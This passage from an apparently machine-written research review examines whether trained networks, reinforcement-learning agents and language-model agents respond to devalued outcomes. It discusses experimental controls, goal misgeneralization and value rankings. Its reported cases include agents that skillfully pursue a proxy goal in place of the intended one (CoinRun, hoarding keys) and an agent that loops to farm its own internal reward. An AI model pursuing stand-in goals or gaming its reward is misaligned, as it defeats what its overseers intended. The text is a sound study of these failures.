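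Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a network moved its outputs further from the constant guess, and so did speckled noise added to photographs of faces. The noise led a network trained to estimate age to guess higher ages, and the team suspects that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, an altered maze could contain something that resembles a key closely enough to increase reaching.

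### A fall from 95% to 50%

A small calculation shows how a drift toward the constant guess could imitate value sensitivity. Suppose an agent learned the maze by copying recorded games. When a key is visible, it reaches for the key 95% of the time. But reaching makes up only 20% of all its training actions, because most steps consist of walking. The experimenter now alters the maze, and the agent's behavior becomes a mixture with 40% weight on its usual response and 60% on the constant guess:

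0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50

The agent reaches for a visible key only half the time, although neither the key nor the door has lost any value. If the experimenter had also devalued the door, one could easily attribute the whole drop in reaching to the devaluation.

If reaching had made up 95% of all training actions, the constant guess would also be 95% and the rate would not fall. The size of the drop therefore depends on how common the action was across training, which is weak evidence of why the agent performs it. The same process can also make an action more frequent. If the agent performs another action 5% of the time when a key is visible, but that action made up 20% of training, its rate would rise from 5% to 14% (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14).

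The 60% weight is invented, and averaging the probabilities is a simplification. In the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe, the input loses its influence before the network converts its internal scores into probabilities. For a simple choice between reaching and not reaching, averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), matches this mechanism more closely. This gives 0.4 × 2.94 + 0.6 × (−1.39), or about 0.35, which corresponds to a rate of 59%. With either average, the drop would appear as soon as the agent entered the altered maze, whereas the decline in the momentum equation builds up during extinction.

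### Agents trained by reward

Kang and colleagues mainly tested supervised networks, which learn from correct answers. They left to future research the common methods for training agents that act over many steps, including imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients. Applying their finding to a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) trained by reward is therefore an inference.

One of their experiments did involve choosing actions. A network saw a picture and could either name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. One version predicted the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. Its constant guess was −3.5 for naming any class, since a blind answer is right one time in ten, and 0 for abstaining. As the pictures became less familiar, it abstained more often. A standard classifier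 performed about as well on familiar pictures but almost never abstained on unfamiliar ones, because abstaining was never the correct answer in training.

The default thus depends on what the network learned to output. The calculation with 95% and 20% applies to an agent that outputs the probability of each action. If an agent instead estimates the value of each action and chooses the highest, its estimates might drift toward each action's average value in an unfamiliar maze. It could then reach for keys at every step or never, regardless of how often it reached in training.

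In a later experiment, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used reward training to teach the language model Llama 2 7B to answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Correct answers scored 2 points and wrong ones scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 under one reward rule and 0 under another. A random guess scores −1.75 on average, so guessing was better than abstaining under the first rule but worse under the second. On questions that required knowledge the model lacked, it increasingly guessed at random under the first rule and abstained under the second.

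The model's default was therefore the blind response that earned the most reward, regardless of how often it appeared in training. When the same team instead trained the model on correct answers, they could change its default by changing only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. If those answers were half B and half C, the model's answers moved toward an even split between B and C, even though the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters.

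For a reward-trained maze agent, the 20% in the example may therefore be the wrong figure. The agent might instead default to whichever fixed mixture of actions earned the most reward in situations it never learned to handle. If reaching carries no penalty, that mixture might include a lot of reaching. However, the language-model experiment involved single answers, not long sequences of actions, and game-playing agents that skillfully pursue the wrong object in altered levels have clearly not fallen back on a constant guess.

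### A planner that ignores devaluation

Rats that developed an aversion to a food in a different place kept pressing for it even though they would refuse to eat it, which looks like a habit. Garrett and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a simulated agent that chooses every action by planning.

The agent's task has six states. A training trial begins at the lever. Pressing it produces a pellet, and eating the pellet leads to pleasure, worth +1. If the agent doesn't press or doesn't eat, the trial ends in a neutral state worth 0. Illness, another state, is worth −3. The sixth state represents time in the chamber or an injection, with no food present.

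The agent completes 30 training trials and then 30 more, of which 15 start with a pellet and 15 start without food. In the paired condition, eating now leads to illness and the trials without food are harmless. In the unpaired control condition, eating still leads to pleasure and illness occurs on the trials without food. The agent is given the worth of illness at the start but has to learn that eating now leads to it, so the simulation represents devaluation as a change in the consequences of eating, not in the worth of any state.

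The agent assumes that each trial belongs to a hidden context with its own rules. For each context, it keeps a separate tally of what followed each action. It infers the current context by combining a prior that favors contexts it has encountered often with evidence from the features of the chamber, the presence of the lever, the state in which the trial starts and the results of its actions. The prior odds of an old context with N past trials over a new one are N to α, where α is 0.0000001. After 30 training trials, these odds are 300 million to 1 in favor of the old context.

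A rough calculation from the published settings shows how missing cues can overcome such odds. Three cues represent the lever and three the chamber, and all six were present throughout training. The agent starts each tally with one imaginary case of a cue being present and one of it being absent, so after 30 trials it puts the probability that a given cue will be missing at 1/32 in the old context, compared with 1/2 in a new one. Each missing cue therefore favors a new context by 16 to 1.

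If the aversion training happens in a different place, all six cues are missing, which favors a new context by about 17 million to 1. Starting with a pellet and then falling ill are also surprising, and each multiplies the odds by about 6, bringing them to roughly 600 million to 1, enough to outweigh the prior. If the aversion training happens in the lever chamber, only the three lever cues are missing. Their absence, the pellet and the illness together favor a new context by about 150,000 to 1. But the three chamber cues are present, and each favors the old context by almost 2 to 1, because its probability is 31/32 there and 1/2 in a new context. That lowers the odds to about 20,000 to 1, far too little to outweigh the prior, so the agent assigns the illness to the old context.

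The agent plans by calculating the expected reward of each action from the tallies for the context it has inferred, or from a weighted average across contexts if it is uncertain. If it has recorded the illness in the same context as its training, then after 30 pleasant pellets and 10 that led to illness, the expected reward for eating is about 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. Any further illness makes this negative, so the pellet is worth refusing and pressing for it gains nothing. If the agent has recorded the illness in a separate context, the tallies it uses at the lever are unchanged, and the expected reward for pressing and eating is still about +1.

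The lever test is a single trial in which pressing produces no pellet. Agents in the paired condition pressed much less than the controls when the aversion training had happened in the same place, but there was no difference when it had happened elsewhere (p = 0.87). The effect of devaluation therefore depended on the place (interaction F(1,76) = 19.81, p < 0.001). Garrett and colleagues ran each condition 20 times with four agents per run. Because more runs would have produced a larger F, this value shows that the difference is reliable within the simulation but doesn't indicate how large it would be in an animal.

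The consumption test took place in the lever chamber but began with a pellet and no lever. Agents in the paired condition refused the pellet regardless of where they had learned the aversion. For agents that had learned it elsewhere, the chamber cues matched the original training, but the missing lever and the pellet at the start matched the aversion training. These agents mostly inferred that they were in the aversion context and planned accordingly. The same planner therefore appeared sensitive to value in this test but not in the other.

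Long training had a similar effect without any change of place. With 60 training trials instead of 30, agents in the paired condition no longer pressed significantly less than the controls (p = 0.16), though they still refused the pellet. Garrett and colleagues explain that illness is more surprising after a longer run of pleasant pellets, so the agent is more likely to infer a new context. The tallies also support this explanation, because after 60 pleasant pellets it would take about 20 illnesses in the same context to make eating unattractive, and the procedure includes only 15 trials on which eating can cause illness.

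This result undermines the usual inference that animals have formed a habit if they keep responding after long training, but Garrett and colleagues do not conclude that habits are unnecessary. They think brains probably also use simpler methods than planning. Their model has more difficulty explaining experiments that devalue food by letting animals eat their fill, because fullness would itself be a cue during the test. It also has trouble explaining why animals keep pressing after food stops depending on it. An agent that inferred a new context then would have no reason to expect pressing to produce food there.

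The simulation shows that an agent can fail a devaluation test without having either a habit or an intrinsic goal, but it doesn't establish whether trained networks fail for this reason. Garrett and colleagues gave their agent the states, the rewards and the rule for inferring contexts, while a network would have to learn something equivalent in training. A network seems more likely to do so if its training included rooms with different rules, because applying what it learned in one room to another would then sometimes have reduced its reward.

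If a maze agent worked this way, a check that placed the agent beside the door, already holding a key, would recreate the start of its devaluation training. The agent might refuse to open the door there, yet still collect keys for that door when it started from the usual place in the maze.

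## Reinforcement learning agents under changed observations, rewards and episodes

Researchers usually change a trained agent's environment to test whether its skills carry over or whether it learned to pursue what they rewarded, and seldom to study devaluation. But their experiments alter observations, reward signals or episode structure, often while the outcome keeps its value, so they show how much each kind of change alone can affect behavior.

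### The coin and the contrast

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned points. When the team later placed the coin at random, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

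The team called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as though it were pursuing something other than the reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything useful. The slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrate capability failure with the same game at a different image contrast, which changes the network's input but not the value of the coin.

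*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of failure in one kind of agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully and lost points.

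Capability failure is the greater problem for a devaluation test because it can be mistaken for a loss of interest in the outcome. If an agent continues to act skillfully in an altered maze, that is fairly good evidence that a tendency has survived the change, because an agent whose responses had weakened or drifted toward a constant guess would not get through a level full of enemies.

Even when an agent persists skillfully, its behavior can be hard to describe correctly. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it kept running right, past the place where the critic's predictions were highest. Explaining the actor's behavior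 from the critic's predictions would therefore have been wrong.

Agents also collect some coins only because the coins lie in their path, so the baseline rate is above zero. Langosco and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, estimated this rate by making the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, while Shah and colleagues found nearly identical scores in the two conditions. Counts of how often agents pick up useless keys need the same correction, including the 17% of runs reported for a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

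### Twice as many keys as chests

The keys-and-chests experiment comes closer to devaluation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Opening each chest used up one key. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

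Once the agent holds a key for every unopened chest, any further key is worthless, and in that sense the new ratio of keys to chests devalues the surplus keys. But it also lets keys pile up in the inventory at the top right of the screen, which they had little chance to do in training. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed there, which it already had.

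That mistake has more to do with the display than with the value of a key. It made the agent pursue keys more, so the unfamiliar maze may have made the agent look more attached to keys than it was. The experiment compared only the two ratios. A maze with as many keys, but enough chests to use them all, would help show how much of the hoarding came from the crowded display.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports experiments in which agents trained on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, mixed with varying shares of levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, which distinguish the true goal from the stand-in. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so a lower score in the distinguishing levels isn't simply due to fewer available rewards. With ordinary random sampling, agents kept hoarding keys until the distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. A maze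 in which cheese usually lay in one corner also required about 10%, while a version with the cheese on a dish needed only 1%. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

Each added level gives the agent evidence about the right goal but also makes the test less unfamiliar, so these percentages don't isolate how much evidence an agent needs to learn that goal. For example, a maze with ten keys and three chests favors an agent that stops hoarding, but it also exposes the agent to a maze full of keys. Experimenters could separate these effects by adding levels with ten keys and ten chests, which would make large numbers of keys familiar without making most of them useless.

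### Telling the two failures apart

The same study separates the failures by scoring each agent twice in levels that distinguish the true goal from the suspected stand-in, once on each. An agent that scores well in ordinary levels, then badly on the true goal but well on the stand-in, has kept its skills and misdirected them. This test works if the agent keeps collecting keys. If a devalued agent stops, both scores may be low, as they would be in a capability failure.

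Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require the experimenter to guess one particular goal. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some square in the grid, or that it is following a fixed rule linking what it sees in front of it to an action. Each explanation's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the path, so a lower score means a better fit. Paths to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as goal pursuit and 30 as rule following, which makes goal pursuit almost certain. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored 72 as goal pursuit and 69 as rule following, which makes the probability of goal pursuit only about 7%.

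The team generated these paths from set rules rather than recording them from trained networks, and warned that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The calculation is also less informative when a devaluation test makes everything in the maze worthless, because an agent then has no reason to head anywhere and aimless wandering no longer indicates lost skill.

Schulz and Scheuber draw a related distinction between an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. For an agent trained by reward, a situation calls for an ability when it offers a reward. They recommend that an experimenter who has changed a network's weights check that its unrelated abilities are as good as those of a comparison copy. In the maze experiment, extra training beside a worthless door could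 have damaged the agent's navigation. If the agent can still find its way to another reward, damaged navigation is a less likely reason for leaving the keys alone.

Another option is to read the agent's rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple checks on the input. In its example, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent's rule solved this maze but was not a general rule for reaching the goal. The study then provides mazes with the goal and lava in other places. Reading the tree does not require changing the maze, so it avoids the problem of an unfamiliar test, but a large neural network is much harder to read.

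The two failures can also be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. This estimate depends on what the agent knows about its own abilities, so a lapse in capability can lead it to choose a bad target. Such an agent might abandon the keys in an altered maze because it wrongly judged them to be out of reach. To an observer, it would seem competent but no longer seem to value keys.

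General competence also doesn't guarantee the right goal. Two objectives can call for the same behavior throughout training, as with the button and the lamp. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if they conflict badly in some other environment, training could produce an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong one there. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is.

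### When the rewards stop

Whether a network can detect missing rewards depends on its inputs. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had no memory and chose each action from the current image. With fixed weights and unchanged images, they would act exactly as before if chests stopped giving rewards.

Other agents receive their latest reward as an input. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to choose between two levers. Each lever had its own probability of reward, redrawn for every episode of 100 choices. After 20,000 episodes, they fixed the network's weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It still learned within each episode which lever was better, and it outperformed two standard algorithms written for such problems. A network trained without the reward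 input performed at chance.

In an extinction test, this kind of agent receives a string of zero rewards. Whether that is unusual depends on its training. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two levers whose reward probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With that training, a lever gives no reward in five tries in 1 case in 6, and both levers do so in 1 case in 36. Such a network has seen many runs like this, so if the experimenter disconnects both levers and the agent tries each five times, the zeros are ordinary evidence that both levers are poor.

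In every problem of another set, one lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The chance of five misses on each is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 1 in 170,000, so a network trained only on these problems would almost certainly never have begun an episode this way. Its training gives little indication of what it would do next. It might keep switching levers or settle on one.

If the first network changes its behavior, it has probably adapted to evidence about the task, whereas a change in the second may mean that the unfamiliar input disrupted it. The experimenter would see the same ten zeros in both cases, and neither result would show that the agent had used knowledge it acquired before the test about a devalued outcome.

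An agent may also receive the reward signal without acting on it. The agent that followed the misleading bot had access to its past rewards and should have responded to the penalties by stopping and exploring, but it kept following. A series of penalties while following must have been rare in training, because following the expert had led to the right spheres. An unfamiliar reward signal can therefore leave a response at full strength.

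### An agent that unlearns

Missing rewards have a different effect when training continues. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) trained agents to reach a green square in a small grid. Agents received 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver for each arrival and lost 0.045 points for every step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver was removed, but training continued. Average performance across ten training runs quickly fell to zero.

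This was unlearning rather than generalization decrement, because the grids still came from the same source. With the caregiver gone, moving forward brought only negative reward, and continued training changed the network's weights in response. If the researchers had fixed the weights when the caregiver left, and nothing in the agent's input had signaled the departure, the agent would have kept heading for the square.

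In a separate experiment in the same study, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, fixed their weights so that they could no longer learn, and tested them in grids with five. The agents kept some of their performance, and whatever they lost came from the new grids. But five obstacles also make the square harder to reach, so the loss may reflect that difficulty as well as the unfamiliar observations.

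The researchers also built an agent with a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied rewards of its own once the caregiver had gone. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one that still had a caregiver. It was still earning reward from its second network, so an observer who knew only that the outside reward had stopped might mistake its behavior for a habit. When the team trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to run in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square.

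### Longer episodes

A time limit affects an agent by limiting which situations the agent can reach. Shah and colleagues measured this effect in a grid with apples, shields and monsters. Agents gained one point for each apple and lost one for each monster attack, and a shield destroyed a monster on contact. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, others on 100 or 200. The team then tested eight agents from each group on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

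Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Later, the agents have often destroyed every monster, and shields no longer help. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples over the long episodes than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group, and once the monsters were gone, both groups took shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

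When the monsters disappear, shields become worthless and the 25-step agents face a scene they had hardly ever encountered, so value and context change together. Comparing them with the agents trained on longer episodes doesn't separate the two effects, because those agents had experienced empty grids and had also learned there that shields were useless. The experiment does show that a training time limit can change how often agents pursue an outcome of constant value, since an apple was worth one point to every group.

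### New starting points and a change of phase

Where an agent starts can determine whether it learns about a devaluation. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test with two exits, worth 4 and 2 points. After training, the value of the 4-point exit drops to 1. For a while, the agent starts only in a zone around this exit and can't leave the zone without ending the episode. It should infer from this experience that the other exit is now the better destination from almost everywhere outside the zone.

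Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They repeatedly paused learning and placed the agent at starting points all over the environment. In a small grid, they compared three planning agents that had done equally well before the change. Only one switched to the better exit. Another updated its estimates only for the places it was visiting, and the third relied on two-step predictions that assumed it would keep behaving as it had in training.

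The two unsuccessful planners mostly moved back and forth and reached neither exit, even though they knew the grid from the first phase. A simpler agent without a model of the grid kept going to the devalued exit and so earned more than they did. If only visits to the devalued exit had been counted, the two planners would have seemed sensitive to the change in value, when they were failing to reach either exit. All three planners learned the best route once training episodes could start anywhere again.

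Two deep-learning systems that plan from images, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly in a version of the test with a simulated robot arm. The test is essentially outcome devaluation, but it has no control group that spends the same period confined near the first exit while that exit still gives 4 points. Without that group, it is unclear whether a network's behavior elsewhere changed because of the lower reward or would have changed anyway after long training in one corner.

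### The closest experiment to the animal test

No published study appears to have combined outcome devaluation with a matched-context control in a deep reinforcement learner. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) follows the animal procedure most closely. A simulated robot used a camera to find its way through a T-shaped maze with an exit at each end of the crossbar. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 points and the right exit gave 500. After 40,000 to 320,000 steps of training, the researchers cut the left exit's reward to zero and recorded the next two trials for each of 50 training runs.

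The robot combines a habitual tendency, which depends on what it has seen in the maze, with a goal-directed one, which also depends on an image of the place it should reach. The more certain tendency has more influence. Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the right exit significantly more often after the devaluation. The switch was less marked after 160,000 or 320,000 steps, much as long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation.

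Han and colleagues represented the devaluation by replacing the goal image of the left exit with one of the right exit. Training continued, but two trials leave little time for learning, so the new image probably caused most of the immediate change. A robot given the same image while the left exit still gave a reward of 1,000 would probably have turned right too. The researchers wrote the rule that selects an image of the place with the highest reward. The experiment therefore tests how far habit resists a new goal more than it tests whether a trained network detects that an outcome has lost value.

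The new image could also be disruptive in itself, since the robot had spent its training pursuing the left exit. Longer training might make a different goal image harder to use, which would look like a stronger habit. Another of the team's results is consistent with this, as the goal-directed part of the robot also took longer to readjust after longer training. A suitable control would be to give robots an equally unfamiliar image of the left exit and leave its reward unchanged. If these robots also went left less often, some of the apparent sensitivity to value would be generalization decrement.

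## Language-model agents tested in altered tasks

A language model becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in text and carries out the action it writes back. Such an agent may never have practised the task, but it often succeeds at the first attempt by reading the rules and using what it learned from large amounts of text and from its developer's later training. Because the agent gets the rules from text, an experimenter can devalue an outcome by changing a few words or symbols.

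Generalization decrement, however, becomes harder to define. An experimenter knows in which chamber a rat learned to press a lever. Few outsiders know what text a language model learned from, so they can't easily tell which of two prompts is less familiar to it. (The experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose would get around this by first training the model on the task.)

### A key without a door

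In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. The model saw the whole maze as a grid of characters, with # for a wall, G for the goal and A for its own position. It chose one move at a time and was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

In one set of mazes, the model had to walk over a key to get past a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected the key in 17% of runs.

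The instructions stayed the same. They stated that a key opens doors and that the model must fetch the key if a door blocks its path. They did not state that the key was useless, so the model had to infer this from the absence of a D in the grid.

Removing the door changed both the key's usefulness and the grid, so the fall in key collection from 100% to 17% may not reflect strong value sensitivity. Suppose the model had learned from descriptions of games and puzzles to fetch a key whenever it sees one together with a door. It would collect the key in the original maze and mostly ignore it in the altered one, without working out what the key was for. A model that did work this out would behave the same way. Removing the door also opened a more direct route, which probably gave the model fewer chances to pass the key by accident. The fall alone does not show how much each change contributed.

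General confusion is a less likely explanation. Without the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, compared with 98.7% with the door. If the altered maze weakened anything, it weakened key collecting specifically.

Of the few suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key distracts the model even when the model doesn't collect it. They suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association, learned in training, between keys and progress in games. If so, the model was attracted to keys before it was given the task, whereas the agents in the keys-and-chests experiment acquired their attraction in the mazes.

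The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often wrong moves would go toward the key by chance. In an open area with the goal up and to the right, moves down or left are wrong. If the key lies down and to the left, every wrong move brings the model closer to it, even if the model errs at random. If the key lies down and to the right, half of random wrong moves do, and if it lies in the same direction as the goal, none do. Counting wrong moves toward the same square in mazes without a key would give the chance rate.

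The scoring method also raises the percentage. It scores each move from the model's current position, so if the model leaves its route to fetch the key, the steps toward the key count as wrong and the steps back count as right. Each completed detour therefore adds wrong moves toward the key but none away from it.

### Turned mazes and a choice of paths

To test whether the model depends on a maze's layout, Arghal and colleagues rotated mazes by 90 degrees, reflected them, exchanged their rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the maze's size, the number of walls and the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of original and altered mazes, they found no significant difference in how often the model reached the goal (p = 0.31 for rotation and 0.58 for reflection) or in how many of its moves were optimal (p = 0.84 and 0.78).

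These results make it unlikely that the model relies on a particular orientation, or that every visible change to a grid disrupts its performance. They provide little evidence about the effect of the missing door, because a rotated maze contains the same symbols as the original, and these mazes never had keys or doors.

Other changes lowered the same model's share of optimal moves, from 97.3% in mazes 7 squares wide to 78.7% in mazes 15 squares wide, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in those with the most walls. When the team hid distant squares, the model retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The goal was worth as much as before in all these mazes, but larger, denser and partly hidden mazes are also harder, so unfamiliarity need not be the reason for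 the decline. The team does suspect that the models had little training on problems with hidden squares.

Another comparison tested whether the key itself attracted the model. The maze had two equally short paths to the goal, one with an unneeded key on it. The researchers paired each of 100 runs in this maze with a run in the same maze without the key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Because the paired mazes differ only in the key, a missing door or a change in the walls cannot explain a difference in the model's behavior between them.

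If the model would otherwise take each path half the time, 67.3% is about three and a half standard errors above chance, which would be good evidence of attraction to the key. But Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent. A tendency to move right before moving up, for example, could also have favored that path. They report that the squares the model visited in paired runs overlapped by only about 66%, and they attribute this low overlap to the key. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs in the same maze would also differ, and interpreting the 66% requires knowing by how much.

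The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. The team attributes the lower rate to the key, but in 100 pairs the gap is only about four runs, and a gap that large would often occur by chance. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0% against 74.3%).

Taking this key added no steps, so a model that collected it was still following its instructions. Because the key was useless throughout, the comparison measures how much a key attracts the model, not how the model responds when a key loses its use. Neither the turned mazes nor the two paths separate the effect of losing the door from the effect of the key losing its purpose.

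### A faulty picture of the maze

A model might also fetch a useless key because it has misread the maze. To examine such errors, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It usually put the goal and the model's position in about the right place but showed the walls only vaguely.

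The team checked whether each of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. On average, 57.9% would have been. The team concludes that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from weak pursuit of the goal. The percentage probably overstates how many errors did, because in open space two of the four possible moves bring an agent closer to almost any given square, so many wrong moves would look right even in a poor reconstruction.

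The team used the probe only on mazes without keys or doors. A similar probe of the maze with the missing door could help explain the 17%. If the model's internal representation of the maze still included a door whenever it fetched the key, the model would be fetching the key to open that door, and its representation would not reflect the devaluation.

### Different outcomes in the same prompt

Removing the door changed the key's value by changing the maze. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead changed only the value of an outcome in the prompt.

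Seven language models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach. Other pairs concerned political policies, or people of different religions or nationalities. Rankings calculated from each model's choices correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that if the model's piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promise.

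In devaluation terms, writing is the action and the sponsored outcome is the reward. The low-ranked outcome stands in for a devalued one, although nothing lost value during the experiment and the models had not learned to write for either outcome. The study is therefore relevant to devaluation but does not test it directly. Unlike the experiment with the missing door, it keeps the test context nearly constant.

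The table shows how often the judges preferred the piece from the first prompt named in each row, leaving out ties. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | What differed between the prompts | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | The outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Urged to do well or not | A plea for maximum effort | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
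| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | The description of the writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome or none | The sponsor, the funding and the outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes ended in ties, and the high-ranked outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The results for effort and for the description of the writer show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

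Zhou and Ackerman considered several other explanations for the missing effect. The models could have written better pieces for high-ranked outcomes, because those pieces were no better than the ones from the ordinary prompt, and adding a plea for effort to that prompt improved the writing. Larger gaps in the ranking did not lead to larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays made no difference either.

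Asking a model to choose between outcomes serves much the same purpose as offering a rat the food after a devaluation test. The model's choices confirm that it treats one outcome as better, at least when asked to choose. The rats in the junk-food chamber also preferred one food when they could eat both, but this preference did not affect which lever they pressed. A preference that a model expresses by answering A or B may likewise not carry over to a writing task.

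It is also unclear whether the models treated the sponsor as real. The essays did not actually affect any pandas, and a model that thought the promise was fictional would have no reason to work harder. The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the topic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that naming a preferred outcome does not improve a model's writing, but weaker evidence about whether a model would write better if it could see its work producing that outcome.

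### When the outcome is harmful

The harmful outcomes did affect the writing. Judges preferred the piece written for a harmful cause in only 40.5% of comparisons, and in 29.9% when the task was a grant abstract. Taken alone, this looks like the value sensitivity that did not appear in the main comparison.

But this comparison has the same weakness as removing the door. The other prompt mentioned no sponsor, funding or outcome, so the two prompts differed in more than the value of what the writing would earn. Zhou and Ackerman also picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. Harmful words in a prompt might trigger a reluctant response directly, much as a chamber triggers a habit, rather than through any evaluation of the outcome.

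The main comparison gives some support to this explanation. Its low-ranked outcomes included policies near the bottom of most models' rankings, such as a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. If writing quality depended on the outcome's worth, prompts with these outcomes should have produced worse writing too, but they did not reliably do so. An experimenter could separate the explanations by using the same sentence to promise a harmful outcome in one prompt and a harmless one in another.

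The researchers excluded refusals before the judging, which keeps the comparison of quality meaningful because a refusal should not count as a bad essay. But refusing is the clearest way for a model to stop working for an outcome, so the 40.5% leaves out the strongest responses to the harmful prompts.

### Hard work and promotion

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ranking procedure that Zhou and Ackerman used. The paper also tested whether language models value some situations as means to others, which is closer to the question about the key.

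They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. Each starting situation leads to the good ending with a certain probability. From a model's choices between pairs of situations, the team calculated how much the model values all four. If it values the starting situations only as means, their values should follow from those of the endings:

value of a start = p × value of the good ending + (1 − p) × value of the bad ending

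Here p is the probability that the start leads to the good ending. Suppose working hard brings a promotion 70% of the time and taking it easy brings one 20% of the time. If a model values promotion at 1 and no promotion at −1, it should value working hard at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and taking it easy at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

Mazeika and colleagues searched for the values of the endings that best fitted all four of a model's measured values, and recorded the remaining mismatch. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, but it remained large when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They take this as further evidence that models value some situations as means to an end.

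The interpretation of this result depends on whether the prompts included the unrealistic probabilities. If the team changed the probabilities only in its own calculation, the models answered the same questions as before, so unfamiliar prompts cannot have caused the larger mismatch. It would follow from the arithmetic alone. With the two probabilities swapped, the formula gives −0.6 for working hard and 0.4 for taking it easy, the reverse of what the model's choices showed. The formula could match those choices only if a missed promotion were given a higher value than a promotion.

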